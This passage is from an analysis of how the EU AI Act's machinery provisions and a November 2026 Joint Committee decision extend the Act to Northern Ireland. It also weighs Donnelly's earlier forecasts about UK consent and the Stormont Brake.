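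The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) includes a UK government memorandum on the change. Under the original AI Act, the high-risk requirements would have applied directly to AI in machinery. Under the amendment, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management, data, technical documentation and human oversight. These rules must apply from 2 August 2028 and will apply directly in Northern Ireland whether or not the AI Act does. This binds the Commission more firmly than the older articles, which only require it to take the Act into account.

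After talking to manufacturers and other interested groups, including at two meetings in Belfast, the government concluded that relatively few products would currently be affected. The AI must work as a safety component, and the machine must be of a type that already needs an outside safety assessment (including types whose makers can skip the assessment by following official standards). A saw with AI that stops the blade when a hand comes near could meet both conditions, but one with AI that only tracks how efficiently it cuts would not.

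The Assembly committee held an inquiry in August 2026 and found that the European Union's amendment did not differ significantly from the existing law and would not have a significant lasting impact on everyday life. Its public survey received no responses, and the only reply to the consultation was an email from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Nobody in the Assembly triggered the Stormont Brake against the amendment before the 10 September deadline.

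Donnelly was therefore right about the mechanism. He did not predict what would happen with machinery, but he could hardly have done so, since the Commission only proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025.

### The November 2026 decision

Donnelly also thought the Commission was unlikely to have published the main proposal without sounding out the UK first. He suspected that the UK had given "some assurances behind the scenes" and saw "a good chance that the Proposal may make some progress".

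There was little public sign of agreement for a long time. In March 2025, a UK government spokesperson would not say whether ministers would accept the proposal, according to Irish Legal News' *UK government refuses to be drawn on applying EU AI Act*. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025) adopted the EU's negotiating position three weeks after the proposal. In November 2025, Narayan was still describing the UK as "assessing the proposal". Officials from the two sides finished discussing the Act's implications only in May 2026, according to the UK Government's *Joint Statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026). The UK had not yet made a decision on 3 August, according to the memorandum on machinery.

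The UK and the EU adopted three decisions in the Joint Committee on 10 November 2026, including one on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026) describes the meeting. The Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026), the AI decision, adds a newly adopted EU law to Annex 2. The UK has thus given the consent that Donnelly's article described, more than nineteen months after the Commission asked for it.

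The joint statement doesn't specify which parts of the AI Act the decision covers or whether ministers relied on one of the exceptions to the applicability motion. The EU's 2025 position covered only the Act's application to products placed on the market. The decision probably has a similar limit, and lawyers may soon have to separate goods from services. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so it is too soon to know whether Belfast firms will suffer the disadvantage that Scannell predicted.

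Donnelly correctly forecast progress, though he cautiously predicted only "a good chance" of "some progress". His suspicion about private assurances remains unproven. More than a year of talks makes a firm promise in March 2025 unlikely, but an informal signal that the idea was acceptable would be consistent with the record.

His reasoning for that suspicion looks weaker now, because a published EU proposal is evidently not a reliable sign that the UK has already agreed. On the same day in April 2025, the EU adopted a matching position on another new law, the Cyber Resilience Act. The two proposals went through the same talks, but in November 2026 the Joint Committee left the Cyber Resilience Act for later.

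Donnelly's last forecast was that the proposal might put more pressure on Northern Ireland's "already-fragile" institutions, because unionists oppose further differences from the rest of the UK and could not use the Stormont Brake against a new law. Unionist politicians had already tried to use the brake over chemical labelling, but the UK government had rejected the attempt in January 2025.

The strain over EU law has continued, but AI has not been an obvious cause. In November 2026, 34 Assembly members tried to use the brake against changes to EU customs law. Bryant (2026) told Parliament in *Stormont Brake* that the Northern Ireland Secretary had refused their request on 18 November. The members had submitted it four days before the Joint Committee adopted its decision on AI.
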